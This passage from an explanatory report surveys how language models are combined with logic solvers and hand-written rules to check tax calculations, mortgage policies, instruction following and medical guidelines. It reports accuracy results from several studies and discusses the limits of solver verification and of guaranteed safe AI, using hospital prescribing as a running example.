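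limit = max(10,000, 40,000 − 0.30 × max(0, income − 500,000))

in dollars. With an income of $550,000, it is 40,000 − 15,000 = $25,000.

After a model drafts the functions, the system runs them on sample returns with known correct values. When a cell's value is wrong, the model rewrites that cell's function, and the system reruns the samples. Han and colleagues then tested the finished program on different returns, written by accountants. The table shows the percentage of 2025 returns with no mistakes.

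| Model | Answers directly, with web search | Drafts a program once | Repairs it cell by cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 66 | 95 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64 | 52.5 | 85 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48 | 55 | 72.5 |
| GPT-5.5 (Medium) | not tested | 17.5 | 95 |
| Qwen 3.6 8B | not tested | 0 | 0 |

Han and colleagues emphasise the contrast between 66 and 100 percent, but those figures may come from different sets of returns. They say they used 51 returns, yet the percentages for direct answers fit a set of 50, and those for the programs fit a set of 40.

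Drafting a program did not always help. Claude Opus 5.5 did better by answering directly than by using the first program it drafted. Repairs can also introduce errors. On the 2024 forms, GPT-6's first draft got every return right, but only 86 percent were right after an ordinary debugging procedure in which the model revises the whole program. This is another reason for a hospital to rerun its old tests after every change to its rules.

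Han and colleagues also ran a much stricter check on 50 randomly chosen cells. For each cell, Claude Code, an AI programming tool, had to prove that Opus 5.5's function and the reference version give the same result for every possible input, or find an input for which they differ. It proved 43 pairs equivalent. Opus's version was wrong in six of the other seven, and the reference was wrong in the remaining one, where it gave some widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 instead of $200,000.

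Twelve percent of Opus's sampled cells were wrong for at least one input, with a rough 95 percent confidence interval of 6 to 24 percent. Yet Opus's programs calculated about 98 percent of the cell values in the test returns correctly, probably because ordinary returns rarely reach the faulty parts. The sample returns used for repairs exercised 93 percent of the cells but only 44 percent of the branches, the alternative paths a program can take depending on its conditions. The test returns exercised about 73 percent of the branches. In a hospital, the untested branches would be the ones for unusual patients, for whom written rules are supposed to be most valuable.

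Everyday knowledge is harder to draft than tax rules because there are no official instructions to draft it from. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) call the use of language models for such knowledge under-explored in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*. They give the example of "the bottle contains wine" and "the wine contains alcohol". If a model represented "contains" by the same relation in both sentences, a reasoning engine with the rule that people can pour out what a thing contains would conclude that they can pour the alcohol out of the wine.

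### Translating cases for a solver

*LINC* (2023), an early example of the second design, used a language model to translate statements into first-order logic and a theorem prover to do the deduction. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) tested this kind of system on 100 invented tax cases. The cases depend on nine sections of the US tax code, which earlier researchers had edited to remove ambiguities.

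Jurayj and colleagues compared three ways of using language models to calculate tax. A model either calculated the tax itself, translated both the law and the case into Prolog, or translated only the case and used Prolog rules that people had written. In the third method, the model also saw five similar cases with correct translations. If the Prolog program failed or ran for more than ten seconds, the system abstained.

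| Model and method | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, direct | 48 | 52 | 0 | $533 |
| GPT-4.1, translates law and case | 39 | 31 | 30 | $229 |
| GPT-4.1, translates case only | 87 | 8 | 5 | $248 |
| GPT-5, direct | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299 |
| GPT-5, translates law and case | 53 | 13 | 34 | $123 |
| GPT-5, translates case only | 86 | 9 | 5 | $16 |

The last column estimates what the mistakes would cost per return. If the system overstates the tax, the cost is the full excess. If it understates the tax by more than $5,000 and more than 10 percent of the amount due, the cost is a penalty of 20 percent of the shortfall. A smaller shortfall costs nothing, and an abstention costs $270, the average American's expense for filing a return. For someone who owes $40,000, an answer of $30,000 would cost $2,000, an answer of $41,000 would cost $1,000, and an answer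 of $36,000 would cost nothing.

Human-written rules and worked examples made a large difference, especially for GPT-4.1. When GPT-5 also had to translate the law, it got fewer cases right than by direct calculation, but also fewer wrong, because it abstained more often. Another model, o3, however, improved from 56 correct answers to 75 when it translated the law itself.

With human-written rules, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 made almost the same number of mistakes, but GPT-4.1's mistakes cost about 16 times as much. This gap may be partly luck, because a few large errors can account for most of the cost and the estimate for GPT-4.1 is very uncertain ($248 ± $342). A hospital would also learn little about the harm translation errors cause by counting them.

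These results also depend on unusually tidy material. The correct answers came from the same human-written Prolog rules, so the test could not reveal mistakes in them. *DeonticBench* (2026) extends such tests to airline baggage, housing and immigration, where some decisions require weighing several factors instead of calculating an amount.

### Checking answers against rules

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a version of the third design under the name Automated Reasoning checks. Its *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) demonstrates the service with a bank's mortgage policy. A customer uploads a document of up to about 100 pages, and the service drafts rules and variables from it. The customer tests and corrects the draft. The service then translates a language model's answers into logic and compares them with the rules.

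Suppose the policy requires a credit score of at least 620 and a down payment of at least 5 percent. A chatbot tells an applicant with a score of 650 that she qualifies. The service reports this answer as valid if she has said she can pay 10 percent, and as invalid if she has said she can pay only 2 percent. If she hasn't mentioned a down payment, it reports "satisfiable", meaning the answer could be true under some assumptions.

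To test the draft, the service can generate scenarios that the rules allow and ask the customer whether they could really happen. If an applicant with a score of 400 gets a mortgage in one scenario, a banker will see at once that a rule is missing or wrong. Checking scenarios is probably easier for the banker than reading the formulas.

The claim of up to 99 percent accuracy comes from the vendor, AWS, which repeated it in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). Its earlier announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), describes the figure as accuracy "at detecting correct responses". That does not measure how many wrong answers get through, which is what a bank most needs to know. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a checker that approves everything will recognise all 950 correct answers and miss all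 50 errors.

*VERAFI* (2025) states that Amazon's product implements the method in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025). In this method, each rule has a formal version and an ordinary-language version. The ordinary-language version makes review easier, but a reviewer who reads only that version will miss an error that is only in the formal one.

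Checking a model's output with logic can still be more accurate than asking another language model to judge it. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) tests programs that check whether a model's output follows its instructions. When GPT-4.1 checked a word limit by itself, it tended to estimate the number of words instead of counting them. The other checkers in the comparison approved about 10 percent of bad outputs or rejected about 10 percent of good ones. The checker with a logic solver made far fewer mistakes of both kinds, but it still made some, partly because GPT-4.1 misinterpreted some instructions.

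An answer can also pass a correct logical check and still mislead its reader. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) argues that people routinely infer more from a sentence than it logically implies. For example, "this drug is safe for adults" implies "this drug is safe for adults or children", because an "or" statement is true if either part is. A parent would take the second sentence to mean that the drug is safe for both. The paper suggests having a language model look for misleading conclusions like this after the logical check, since the model tends to draw the same inferences as people.

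### What the solver does not guarantee

In all three designs, the solver guarantees only that its result follows from the formulas. The formulas could still misrepresent the text, and the text itself could be wrong.

*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) shows how easily a wrong translation can escape notice. Reversing an inequality changes the meaning of a formula, but a solver may report both versions as satisfiable. For example, if a guideline calls for a warning when a dose is above 40 milligrams, a model might write "dose < 40" instead of "dose > 40". Both formulas are satisfiable because some doses meet each condition. The mistake shows up only if someone adds another statement, such as one requiring a warning for a 50-milligram order.

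A translation can also be too literal. *Autoformalizing Natural Language to First-Order Logic* lists unstated background knowledge among the main difficulties of translating text into logic. For example, a guideline that rules out penicillins may not mention that amoxicillin is one, because its writer assumes every reader knows this. A literal translation of the guideline would not block amoxicillin. To make the rule safe, the model has to add the missing fact, but a reviewer who compares the translation with the text line by line might delete it as an invention.

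Sometimes the text has no single correct translation. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) translates English into a logic for the order of events, which can express requirements such as "after the light turns red, the car must eventually stop". Its developers removed 48 percent of the data in existing test collections because it was ambiguous or inconsistent. High scores on the original collections may therefore be weak evidence of accurate translation. On two strictly filtered collections, NeuroSTAR translated 96.4 and 100 percent of the sentences correctly.

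It had more trouble with traffic law, mainly because its vocabulary lacked terms for some things in the law. A language model can suggest a new term, such as "funeral procession", but a car can't use a rule with that term unless its sensors and software can recognise a funeral procession.

### How reviewers and repeated translations help

How well people can check a model's draft depends on what they look at. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) examines the rules that determine who may use which files and services in a cloud system. On the hardest part of its user study, participants judged changes to a policy correctly 39 percent of the time without a tool that described the requests the policy would allow, and 93 percent of the time with it.

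The tool calculates the exact set of allowed requests and then uses a language model to simplify the description. It compares the simplified version with the exact one by counting requests, and if they differ too much, it shows the exact version. A pharmacist could similarly review drafted rules by looking at which patients would get penicillin under the new rules but not the old ones.

Another method is to translate the same sentence several times and compare the results, as *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) does with requirements for medical devices. Suppose an infusion pump must sound an alarm "if the flow stops or the battery is low and the patient is connected". With F for stopped flow, B for low battery and C for a connected patient, a model might write either of these:

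F ∨ (B ∧ C)

(F ∨ B) ∧ C

A solver can search for a situation in which the two formulas give different results. It finds one where the flow has stopped and the patient is not connected. The alarm sounds under the first formula but not under the second. An engineer can then ask a nurse whether the alarm should sound in that situation, and the nurse doesn't need to understand the logic to answer.

However, translations that agree may all be wrong in the same way. With human-written tax rules, GPT-4.1 gave 8 wrong answers in 100 cases. If a second translation made independent mistakes at the same rate, both would be wrong in fewer than one case in 100, and they would seldom give the same wrong amount. But when Jurayj and colleagues required two translations to agree, the system still gave 5 wrong answers, and abstentions rose from 5 to 14. The model apparently tends to make the same mistake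 when it translates a case again.

Agreement between different methods was a stronger test. When the system answered only if GPT-4.1's direct calculation matched the result from its translation, it gave 47 right answers and no wrong ones. It abstained on the other 53 cases, and with only 47 answers, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6 percent. A hospital might accept such a system for decisions that can wait for a specialist, but it would be of little use in an emergency department.

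### Proving that an AI system is safe

Some researchers want to go beyond checking single answers and prove that everything an AI system does is safe. This approach, often called guaranteed safe AI, needs an explicit model of the world, a precise statement of which outcomes are unacceptable, and a program that proves the system will avoid those outcomes if the model is right. Mobileye's safe following distance is a small example. For a prescribing system, the world model would describe each drug's effects, and the requirement might be that a prescription's risk of a fatal reaction stays below one in 100,000. A learned system could then propose any treatment, and nobody would have to understand how it works, because the hospital would use only treatments that came with a proof.

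One objection is that the world model is the weak point, as in the spoiled penicillin example. A proof might even increase the risk, because staff who trust it may stop checking the bottle.

A supporter could reply that an inexact model can still be conservative, because the proof can cover a range of values for each uncertain quantity, as in robust optimisation. The system can also compare the model's predictions with what happens, as HYDRA did, and switch to a simple safe action when they disagree. This works well for a machine that has a safe action available, such as a train that can stop. But a doctor can't leave a serious infection untreated while engineers revise the model.

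Language models could help by writing much larger world models than people could practically write by hand. But they would make translation errors like those in the tax programs, and those errors would be harder to find. Han and colleagues could compare each cell with a human-written program, but no such reference exists for the effects of every drug on every patient.
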